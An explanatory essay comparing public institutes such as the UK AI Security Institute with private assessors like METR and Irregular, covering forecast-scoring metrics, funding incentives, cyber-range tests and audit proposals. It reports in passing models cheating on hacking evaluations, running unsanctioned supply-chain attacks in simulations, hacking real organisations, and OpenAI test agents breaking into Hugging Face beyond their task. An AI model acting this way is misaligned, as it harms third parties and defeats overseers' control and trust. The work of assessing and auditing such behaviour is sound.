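# Public and Commercial Institutions for Assessing the Safety of AI

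## What AI safety assessments are and how an assessor's reliability is measured

A safety assessment of an AI model is a judgement, based on tests or documents, about what harm the model or its developer (the company that builds it) could cause and how well the developer prevents that harm. The developer usually makes the first assessment. Outside assessors may then make their own. These are firms and nonprofits that specialise in testing models, and institutes that governments have set up since 2023. Officials, business customers, insurers and the public rely on these judgements, and few of them could repeat the work. Some rules now require an outside assessment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to use independent external evaluators, and that Illinois' SB 315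 requires large developers to hire a third party for a yearly audit.

### What an assessment contains

Suppose an assessor wants to know whether criminals could use a new model to break into company networks. It starts with a capability test, which measures what the model can do without its protections. It switches them off and sets ten hacking tasks, of which the model completes six. Next, it tests the safeguards by switching the protections back on and having testers try to talk the model into helping with an attack. They need nine hours to find a wording that works every time. Finally, the assessor makes a judgement of risk. It considers both results alongside what it knows about criminals and network defences, and concludes that serious misuse is unlikely in the first year after release.

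The example is invented, but real assessments have the same parts, though rarely all in one document. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is a security company's report on a model that OpenAI released in September 2026. It gives a count (the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, against 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol) and a judgement that offensive use of the model "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems". For safeguards, the UK government cites how long testers at its AI Security Institute took to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way to get around a model's protections. The developer Anthropic summarises its own risk findings in a table that includes observed behaviour, current mitigations and an overall rating. One such table lists a willingness to take misaligned actions (actions nobody intended) to finish difficult tasks, but still gives an overall rating of "very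 low".

The counts are measurements and the rating is a forecast based on them, so they need different checks. Anyone with the same model, tasks and settings can repeat a measurement. With only ten tasks, a second result of five or seven would be unremarkable, but a result of one would mean that somebody had made a mistake or changed the conditions. The UK institute (AISI) found that raising the cap on the computing power a model may use in a test changes its measured capability, so a score of six out of ten means little unless the cap is also reported.

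Checking a forecast requires waiting to see what happens, because repeating the test cannot check it. Even then, one outcome settles little, since a disaster rated "unlikely" may still happen. A sound measurement also does not guarantee a sound forecast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a gap between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in real use, and concludes that benchmark results do not reliably predict the latter. Scoring forecasts also requires probabilities and outcomes to compare them with, but some risk ratings do not give probabilities. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

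### Who makes assessments, who pays and who reads them

OpenAI is an example of a developer that assesses itself. Its *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra, places the model at the company's "Critical" level of hacking capability and describes it as better aligned than its predecessor. OpenAI pays for this work, and its staff use the results to decide whether a model may go into internal use. Customers and officials read the published version. Self-assessments can also include unfavorable findings, such as OpenAI's disclosure that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

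The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have hired Irregular, a commercial assessor, to find out how people might use their models for cyberattacks or fraud and to recommend remedies. Irregular's money comes from these developers and from investors. It announced an $80 million funding round and revenue in the millions. Its findings are written mainly for the developers, and the public gets a short article. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) also mentions another commercial assessor, Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh firm that attacks models before their release to find weaknesses.

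METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit funded by donations. It publishes for the public, governments and companies. It accepts no funding from AI companies and declines donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses a significant amount of free access to the companies' models.

The UK institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so taxpayers provide its £66 million a year. AISI says its task is to inform governments "so they can keep the public safe". Its findings therefore go first to ministers and officials, but it also shares findings with developers and publishes some of them.

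These labels only roughly indicate where an assessor's money comes from. METR, for example, lists the UK institute among its donors and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. An assessor can also depend on developers without taking money from them, since METR's work would be harder if a developer withdrew the free access it provides.

### Why a flattering assessment is hard to recognise

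An assessor may find no serious problem either because the model is safe or because the test was weak. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the worst behaviour found in an evaluation is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. To tell how close that bound is to the truth, a reader needs to know how long the testers had, what the developer let them see, which methods they used and what they left out.

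Readers can seldom find out how reliable an assessor is. According to Brundage and colleagues, assessors mostly work under confidential contracts that they negotiate separately with each developer, and the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Public reports often omit details of the method, and some system cards, the documents that developers publish alongside new models, do not name the outside testers. An assessor that hopes to test the developer's next model may also soften a finding to stay on good terms. Several of the paper's authors work for assessors, and they rely on their own experience where published sources are lacking. Their account is therefore closer to informed testimony than to a survey, and it does not estimate how often assessors soften findings.

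Irregular's report on Astra thanks OpenAI for its "commitment to testing and security". This may be ordinary courtesy between firms that worked together or deference to a client, and readers cannot tell which from the numbers in the report.

Access to non-public material can reveal weaknesses that are not visible in a published summary. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model, and it gave METR non-public material for the review. METR found the sample small and the questions too coarse, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion anyway because of other evidence, including its own tests. So a developer can be right about the risk and still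 publish an inadequate case for it.

Two honest assessments can also reach different conclusions. OpenAI based its claim that Astra was better aligned partly on a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which the model drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Twenty-five days later, AISI reported that, in its own simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be true because the tests differ, but this means that the choice of test affects the main conclusion. There is no agreed list of tests to hold an assessor to. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on protocols, scope or how assessors should disclose their results.

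### Four measures of a forecaster's record

A reader who cannot judge a single report can instead judge the assessor's record over many. Weather forecasters have long checked their past forecasts against what happened, a practice they call verification. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) sets out the standard measures and applies them to almost 13 million rain forecasts from one public and two commercial providers.

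An assessor states a probability q that an event will happen, and the outcome x is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not.

Bias is error that leans in one direction on average, as opposed to error that scatters both ways. The mean error measures it:

mean error = average of q − average of x

A positive average error means that the assessor overstates risk, and a negative one means that it understates risk. Calibration is a stricter requirement than an average error of zero, because large errors in opposite directions can cancel out. An assessor is well calibrated if, for every probability it uses, events given that probability happen about that often. For example, events it gives a 20% probability should happen about 20% of the time.

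The Brier score is the average squared gap between statement and outcome. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better:

Brier score = average of (q − x)²

Some events are harder to forecast than others, so a raw Brier score can mislead. CustomWeather, one of the two commercial providers, forecasts rain over 24 hours where the others forecast it over 12. Outcomes vary more over the longer period, and Bickel and colleagues note that the company would get a worse Brier score even if it were just as skilled. The skill score corrects for this. It compares the forecaster with somebody who knows only the base rate, the share of all the events that happen, and states that figure every time:

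skill score = 1 − (Brier score ÷ Brier score for always stating the base rate)

A perfect forecaster scores 1. A forecaster who does no better than the base rate scores 0, and one who does worse gets a negative score.

Suppose an assessor gives a 20% chance to each of 100 events, of which 5 happen. The mean error is 0.20 − 0.05 = +0.15. Each of the 5 events that happened adds (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64 to the Brier score's sum, and each of the other 95 adds 0.20² = 0.04, so the score is (3.2 + 3.8) ÷ 100 = 0.070. An assessor that gave every event a 5% chance would have scored 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The skill score is therefore 1 − 0.070 ÷ 0.0475, or about −0.47. The table compares the first assessor with three others on the same events.

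| What the assessor states | Mean error | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for all 100 events | +0.15 | 0.070 | −0.47 |
| 5% for all 100 events | 0 | 0.0475 | 0 |
| 0% for all 100 events | −0.05 | 0.050 | −0.05 |
| 50% for ten events, of which 5 happen; 0% for the other 90 | 0 | 0.025 | +0.47 |

The assessor that always says 5% is unbiased and perfectly calibrated, but useless for deciding which model to hold back. Only the last assessor in the table distinguishes dangerous cases from harmless ones, an ability forecasters call resolution.

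The assessor that always says 0% misses all five events but still scores much better than the one that overstated the risk at 20%. When harm is rare, the Brier score barely distinguishes an assessor that always says 0% from one that knows the base rate. It also penalizes a missed catastrophe and a false alarm equally if the forecasts are off by the same amount, though few governments would consider them equally bad. Readers can better detect flattery by checking the sign of the mean error alongside the score, because the sign shows whether an assessor understates or overstates risk on average.

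The length of the record also matters, because accurate forecasts can look wrong by chance when there are only a few of them. If each of the 100 events had truly had a 20% chance, independently of the others, about 20 would have happened, give or take 4, so luck can hardly explain a count of 5. But if an assessor had made only five such forecasts and none of the events had happened, the forecasts could still be accurate, since luck alone would produce that result about a third of the time.

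### Why the Brier score rewards honesty, and other rewards may not

*Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) calls a scoring rule strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what it believes, and only by doing so. The Brier score has this property. For an assessor that believes the probability is p and states q:

expected score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

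which is lowest at q = p, since the second term does not contain q.

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, an assessor that believes an event has a 20% chance expects a score of 0.16 if it reports 20% and 0.1825 if it reports 5%. Its expected score is best when it reports what it believes. Some other rewards lack this property. *Foresight Arena* (2026) observes, for example, that a trader in a betting market can raise its profit by staking more on near-certain events, without forecasting any better.

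Assessors of AI models get their income from contracts, donations or public budgets, which can give them reasons to misstate risk. Suppose an assessor believes the risk is p and states it as q. If it cares about its Brier score but also loses business at a constant rate k as q rises, it will minimise (q − p)² + kq, so its best statement is q = p − k/2. With k at 0.1, an assessor that believes the risk is 20% will state 15%. This worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.0025, because the penalty is the square of the difference between q and p. An official whom the press will blame for a missed danger, but nobody will blame for a false alarm, has the opposite incentive. The sign of k changes, and an official who believes the risk is 20% will state 25%.

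In both cases the squared term limits the shading, but it applies only if somebody scores the assessor and the assessor cares about the score. Without it, only the assessor's conscience and reputation limit the shading, and reputation is a weak check where readers cannot tell good work from bad.

An assessor's reliability might depend on who owns it, who pays it, who can dismiss it, or whether anyone checks its record. It is hard to tell which of these four factors matters because they tend to occur in the same combinations. Irregular is privately owned, and the developers it tests both pay it and can decline to hire it again. The UK institute belongs to a government that also funds it and can replace its leaders. Other combinations are possible. Insurers or a regulator could pay a private firm, and a public institute could publish probabilities and let outsiders score them.

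## The case for public institutes

Rishi Sunak founded the UK institute as prime minister because, he says in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), "companies can't be left to mark their own homework". He calls checking their work "the job of democratic institutions". *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), from the think tank Brookings, urges the US Congress to make the US center permanent. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), argues that London is for now the best place for an independent review of a dangerous model.

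The case for public institutes has five parts. The market pays for too little assessment. A public body has no client to lose, can use secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, can put every developer through the same tests, and can be required by lawmakers to publish. Each part depends on conditions that the UK institute meets only partly.

### The UK institute

Sunak traces the institute to a meeting in Downing Street in 2023, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told him that AI's abilities were accelerating. He announced it that November at a summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and gave it a focus on security. Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute* lists the priorities as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child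 sexual abuse. In practice, AISI also still studies whether people can keep control of AI systems and how chatbots influence opinions.

AISI has a budget of £66 million a year and employs more than 100 technical staff. A May 2026 New York Times report, reprinted in The Star, similarly counts roughly 100 employees and puts total government funding at £360 million, enough for about five and a half years at the current rate. At the article's exchange rate, the annual budget is about $88 million, while the US center was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. The maximum salary below the senior leaders is £145,000, and many of the institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies.

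The institute cannot order a developer to do anything. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, listed the lack of such powers among ten gaps in British rules in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The government had already moved to fill this gap. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, it proposed a clause in October that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

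The institute has no legal powers, but according to CEPA it has tested more than 30 advanced models and found major safety gaps in every leading one. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the parent department's annual report, write that "dozens" of vulnerabilities were found in models before release.

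A department benefits from a high count, so acknowledgements from developers would be better evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* credits "internal and external jailbreak testing" together, so readers cannot tell from it how much the institute contributed. Even an exact count would be only a lower bound.

### Who would pay for an assessment

A published safety assessment is what economists call a public good, because one person's use leaves no less of it for others and nobody can easily shut out those who do not pay. Suppose a thorough test of a new model costs £1 million and would save each of 200 banks £20,000. The banks would save £4 million between them, but no bank will spend £1 million to save £20,000, and each would prefer the others to pay. A government can solve this by funding the test through a small tax on everyone.

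A Brookings commentary bases its case for public institutes on incentives. Companies in a hurry may neglect protection, and public test results let customers reward those that don't. The commentary cites a report that found the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 more likely than comparable US models to produce harmful material and malicious code, and it calls publishing this "a public service". But the report came from Enkrypt AI, a private security firm, so private firms evidently publish some assessments already, and donors fund others through METR.

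The case for public institutes therefore depends on these sources supplying too little testing, or the wrong kind. This is plausible, because a firm can test a released chatbot cheaply and gain publicity, but has less reason to spend months building a difficult test and then give the results away. But nobody has measured the shortfall, and the argument covers only work that the institute publishes. The Star reports that the institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. That research may still protect people, but others, such as banks, cannot use it.

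### Having no client to lose

Unlike a commercial assessor, the UK institute loses no sales by stating a risk in full. This would make its judgements more honest only if developers had no other way to pressure it, but they decide whether it sees their unreleased models.

Testers' career hopes may also create a conflict of interest. Many of the institute's staff come from AI companies, and some describe their time in government as a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave. Some may then want jobs at the companies whose models they tested. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, had a related conflict as an early investor in Anthropic, and he sold his stake after he joined. He gave up a large potential gain, since the company's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a prospective $900 billion by May 2026. But there is no remedy as simple as selling shares for a tester's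 hopes of a future job.

A public institute also answers to ministers, and the US center's troubles suggest that they can be as demanding as any client.

### Secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks

Granados Hernández argues that government institutes matter partly because they have national security information that developers lack. To judge whether a chatbot could help somebody build a biological weapon, a tester needs to know where real attempts go wrong, because a model that solves a problem on which past weapons programmes failed adds far more danger than one that repeats a textbook. Governments keep much of what they know about those failures secret.

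The UK institute is well placed to get classified intelligence. Some of its staff come from the intelligence agencies, and its interim director in early 2026, Adam Beaumont, had been the chief AI officer of GCHQ, which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity. But the argument holds only if the agencies share what they know and that knowledge changes the tests, and outsiders can't check either. Governments also give security clearances to contractors, so public institutes keep this advantage only as long as officials refuse to give private assessors the same briefings.

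Other assessors cannot repeat a test whose details are classified, so readers have to take the result on trust.

### One yardstick for every developer

When each developer picks its own tests, customers cannot compare the results. A public institute can run the same tests on every developer's models. AISI has a set of 95 hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert tasks on average, slightly more than Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Common tests also allowed AISI to estimate that models with downloadable weights lagged behind closed ones by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

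A benchmark can work even if private firms help to build it, as the security firms Crystal Peak Security and Irregular did with the harder tasks. It matters more that every developer takes part and that the scores measure what they appear to measure. Cheating can make the scores misleading, and in July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

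More than a dozen countries have created institutes, and Granados Hernández warns that companies could face a patchwork of overlapping tests if each government develops its own. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the UK institute, doubts that any single outside assessor could set standards for the world.

### The Zero Energy report

The institute's most ambitious test so far shows that a shared benchmark is valuable but can quickly become too easy. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. The institute then built harder networks and published the results from the hardest on December 1, 2026, in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

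Zero Energy is the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, helped review its design. Earlier test networks contained a weak path for models to find, but this one had no deliberate way in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the model started on a machine with access to the network but without a login for the company's systems. It had to take control of the research division's Windows computers by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password. It received no guidance beyond this goal.

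| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Luck is a poor explanation for these results, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would win twelve times in a row only about once in twenty tries. The models also formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier networks. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking ability.

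Zorz notes that the institute devoted much of its technical report to caveats. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not show what the public can do with the models. The network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. One standard Windows defence was off because it worked badly in the simulation. The network was also small and ran entirely on the company's premises, while most organisations now rely partly on cloud services.

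The most awkward caveat is that a misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected machines without first breaking into the outward-facing ones, which the designers had meant them to do. The results are therefore good evidence that the models can defeat the inner defences, but weaker evidence that they could have got in from outside. The error matters less for the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, provided that the older model could use the same shortcut.

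In September 2026 Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Three months later the UK institute reported that the same model had broken into a hardened network in every completed run. Both findings can be right because the targets differed, but without a common test a reader would struggle to reconcile them. A company deciding how much to spend on its defences would draw opposite conclusions from the two reports.

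Zero Energy does not yet provide the common test because the institute has published results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test those of other developers. By then the network may be too easy to rank them. Two models beat it on first use, and the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". When every new model passes a test, a harder replacement can distinguish between them, but its results can't be compared with those of older models that took only the original test.

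### A duty to publish

A legislature can order a public body to publish, and the UK institute already discloses a good deal, including its own failures. Risky Business' *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky hacky* describes a 2026 test by the institute in which two models tried to hack real organisations. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off their safety features, and it admitted that its real-time monitoring had been inadequate. In October it published a further investigation of why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had acted as it did. A firm that sells its competence to clients would have found these disclosures harder to make.

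So far, however, the institute largely chooses what to release. Readers can learn little from its silence about a model, since it may have found nothing, found something too dangerous to describe, or never tested the model. The argument works only if a rule requires the institute to publish its findings, including unwelcome ones, by a deadline. A legislature could impose the same rule on private assessors, so the argument supports a publication law more than it supports public ownership.

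### The comparison with weather services and statistical offices

Supporters of public institutes can point to older public bodies that measure things well. Brookings's example is NIST, the US standards agency that houses the US center. Since 2017, NIST has tested face-recognition programs that developers submit voluntarily and ranked them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds. Buyers use the rankings to choose between products, and Brookings wants the same service for general-purpose AI models.

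National weather services and statistical offices strengthen the case for public institutes. Airlines and farmers plan around public forecasts, and unions and employers who agree on little else can bargain over the same official inflation rate. These bodies provide a public good, don't depend on keeping clients, and give everybody the same figures. If public ownership made them reliable, a public AI institute might be reliable for the same reason.

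The success of other public bodies is weak evidence for public AI institutes, because it may not come from public ownership. Weather forecasters learn within a day or so whether it rained, and anyone can check their forecasts. Laws protect many statistical offices from ministers. Face-recognition tests have right answers, because two photographs either show the same person or they do not. An AI institute that forecasts rare disasters from inside a ministry has none of these advantages, though it is just as public. To show that ownership matters, a supporter would need to compare public and private forecasters whose work gets the same scrutiny, or public offices with different degrees of protection from ministers.

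### Whether a public institute has something to sell

British ministers want AI to succeed commercially, and they present the institute's work as helping it do so. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), a government press release, calls AI central to "national renewal" and links the institute's work to cleaner energy and more efficient public services. A government research fund for AI security is meant to remove "barriers to adoption", according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The government is also a possible customer. In ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established*, an account of the 2025 renaming, Anthropic's chief executive looks forward to exploring how Claude could help British agencies. Officials who want to promote or buy a product may hope for a reassuring assessment.

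Security work creates the opposite temptation, because alarming findings help agencies win money and powers. Such work may also favour allies. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly assessed a Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models. The finding may well be correct, but it also suited the American government, which wants the world to buy American AI.

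Brookings answers the commercial worry by arguing that untrustworthy models scare customers away, so honest testing is good for the industry. That is probably true over a decade, but a minister who has just announced a contract with a developer may care more about the next month. The institute's record is a stronger reply. It has reported gaps in every leading model it tested, and it published the Zero Energy results two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, which it would hardly have done if it wanted to reassure buyers.

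Zero Energy is less helpful against the suspicion of alarmism, because the NCSC used the results to urge organisations to reassess their defences. The findings also caused ministers little difficulty, since they concerned a foreign company that had already rated its own model "Critical". A bad finding about a model that the government had just bought for its own services would be a harder test. The risk of such a conflict may be growing. The institute's website still lists it under the science department, but in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) spoke as AI minister for a new department that combines science with business and trade.

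## The case for private assessors

Supporters of private assessors want the work kept outside government because ministers may want a reassuring assessment or an alarming one. They also argue that firms and nonprofits can pay specialists better, change their methods faster, work in many countries and outlast a change of government. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that governments license private regulators and let them compete. Miles Brundage and colleagues set out what private auditors should examine and how deeply. Hadfield is an academic, but some of the other writers have a stake in the outcome. Clark works for the developer Anthropic, and Brundage and several of his co-authors work for assessors.

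### Pay, speed and elections

Hadfield and Clark argue that society invests billions in making AI more powerful and very little in tools for governing it. They want engineers who now do safety work inside AI companies to start businesses that sell oversight, so that investors can back several methods at once. Even if a government could hire these engineers, they say, it would not give them the incentives or support to invent new tools: "This is just not what the public sector is good at." The UK institute's experience suggests that governments can hire such people, since many of its staff turned down far higher pay at AI companies. But the institute used private security firms to help build its hardest tests, which gives some support to the claim that governments are poor at inventing tools.

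A small private body can change its methods quickly, as METR has. Its early work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots under confidentiality agreements, which it asked readers not to call audits in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. By the time of GPT-5, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025*, METR had a new "assurance checklist", and OpenAI's answers helped it judge whether its test results were misleading. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and, METR reports, found several new weaknesses. METR needed the developers' consent for this work, but no minister's approval. The UK institute has also moved fast, however, replacing a beaten test network with a much harder one in under eight months.

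Elections can also change a public institute's priorities. The UK institute got its new name and its focus on security after a change of government. An election can't redirect a body funded by fees or donations, although a change in what its clients or donors want might.

### Regulatory markets

Clark and Hadfield first described their market in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). They argue that legislatures cannot turn broad aims into technical rules fast enough, and that when legislatures leave the rules to industry bodies, unelected people decide how much risk the public should bear.

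Under their proposal, a government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators, which may be firms or nonprofits, work out how to achieve it, and the government licenses those that can show their methods work. Every developer must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and switch later. The government keeps checking the regulators' results and can suspend or revoke a licence.

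Hadfield and Clark apply this to the risk that somebody uses a model to make biological weapons. In their example, the government announces a date by which developers must hire a licensed testing company. A group of experts decides which applicants can establish, with high confidence, that a model would not help terrorists make dangerous toxins, even under the strongest known attacks on its safeguards. At first the experts rely on their own judgement, and over time they add more specific requirements.

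Hadfield and Clark claim less for competition than many supporters of markets, who expect it to improve quality. In their proposal, regulators compete on cost and efficiency, while the licence holds them all to the same public goal. The public's protection therefore depends on whether the government can tell when a regulator falls short. The government can count car accidents but not catastrophes that have not happened yet, and if it mistakes a weak test for a thorough one, developers will buy the weak test because it is cheaper. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models such a market as a game between regulators and AI companies, also makes the government responsible for setting the regulators' incentives.

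A market for private regulators could work across borders without a treaty. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven regulators of face-recognition software. Three check the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one asks panels of people to judge whether the software is fair. Canada accepts all seven, Japan rejects the panels, and the United Arab Emirates rejects the checks on training data. A company that passes one of the statistical tests can sell in all three countries, although each country may set its own targets. However, Brundage and colleagues note that Chinese and American restrictions on moving data can keep foreign assessors out. They knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release.

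Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that their proposal could fail. If only two or three companies develop a type of AI, they cannot support several competing regulators. Regulators may help their clients cheat, and governments may neglect to supervise them, as happened with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A government would also still need technical experts of its own to check the regulators. The proposal would reduce the number of experts a state needs, but a state that can't recruit any could not run the system.

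### What a full audit would examine

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the auditing under public supervision. They argue that most governments struggle to retain enough experts and keep pace with the industry. They add that a government that already writes and enforces the rules would gain too much power if it also did the audits.

Private assessors would audit for four kinds of harm: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. For each, the auditor would check the AI company's claims and compare its practices with laws, industry standards and its own promises.

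The audit would examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can mislead readers about the rest of the company. Even if an auditor shows that a public chatbot refuses every dangerous request, the company may run a more capable version internally without those safeguards, or store its models where a thief could copy them. Auditors need to know which systems exist, what the company uses its computers for, and who decides whether a model is safe to release.

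An auditor can look more or less deeply, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels. The costs are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Main evidence | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Tests of several versions of one system, including its written reasoning; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
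| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to the model's internals; samples of training logs; records of decisions; interviews across the company; repeats of some company tests | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models and training data; power to examine any decision; continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
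| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Records that reveal tampering; checks on hardware; inspections at short notice; several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The paper found that auditing practice at the end of 2025 reached level 1 at most. One of the first examples was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. At this level the auditor largely takes the company's word, so a favourable verdict is weak evidence about a developer that is willing to lie. The paper recommended level 1 as a minimum for all advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It predicted that level 2 would become practical by mid-2026 and gave 2027 as a possible date for the higher levels if serious investment began soon.

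To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit and require a waiting period when people move between audit firms and those companies. Audit firms would have to disclose financial ties, keep consulting separate from auditing and avoid relying heavily on one client. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor.

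These rules do not specify who should pay. The paper warns that an auditor may hope for more work even if its fee doesn't depend on the verdict, and at level 3 it requires someone other than the company to pay. It lists insurers, regulators, business customers and an industry levy as possible sources of funding, but finds too little evidence to recommend any of them.

### Who does the work now

Brundage and colleagues estimate that in late 2025 specialised nonprofits and government institutes together had only a few hundred people working on the safety of advanced AI. Apollo Research, with 15 to 20 staff, tests whether models deceive people. Transluce specialises in examining models' inner workings, and SecureBio in biological risks. FAR.AI and Haize Labs, like Gray Swan, test models' safeguards by attacking them. In December 2025, Brundage's organisation, AVERI, founded the AI Evaluator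 Forum with METR, Transluce and others. The forum has drawn up standards for access, independence and disclosure.

According to Brundage and colleagues, such bodies generally get their money from a mixture of donations and payments from developers. METR takes no payments from developers. It used to accept donations from their employees if the donors were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding, as its founder explained in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*. Its first large grant, about $17 million, came through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Its other donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street.

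A nonprofit can still depend heavily on one source. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, lists on its *Support us* page a single grant of $22.7 million from the funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. A donor has less reason than a developer to want a flattering verdict, but donors who give because they fear AI may prefer an alarming one.

Developers give METR free access to their models, which it sometimes uses for research unconnected with any assessment. In one investigation in the summer of 2026, METR used about $400,000 of free credits from the company it was investigating.

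### METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face

That investigation is a good test of how far a nonprofit can go. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. Hundreds of the agents instead broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the company's inquiry, which used outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike. OpenAI also asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to assess the agents' behaviour.

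METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. They eventually received a copy of the main message board the agents had used to exchange information, and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' unedited reasoning. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

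OpenAI had selected the transcripts, so the investigators checked whether any were missing. They took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is strong evidence that OpenAI did not selectively omit transcripts, though OpenAI also supplied the copy of the board.

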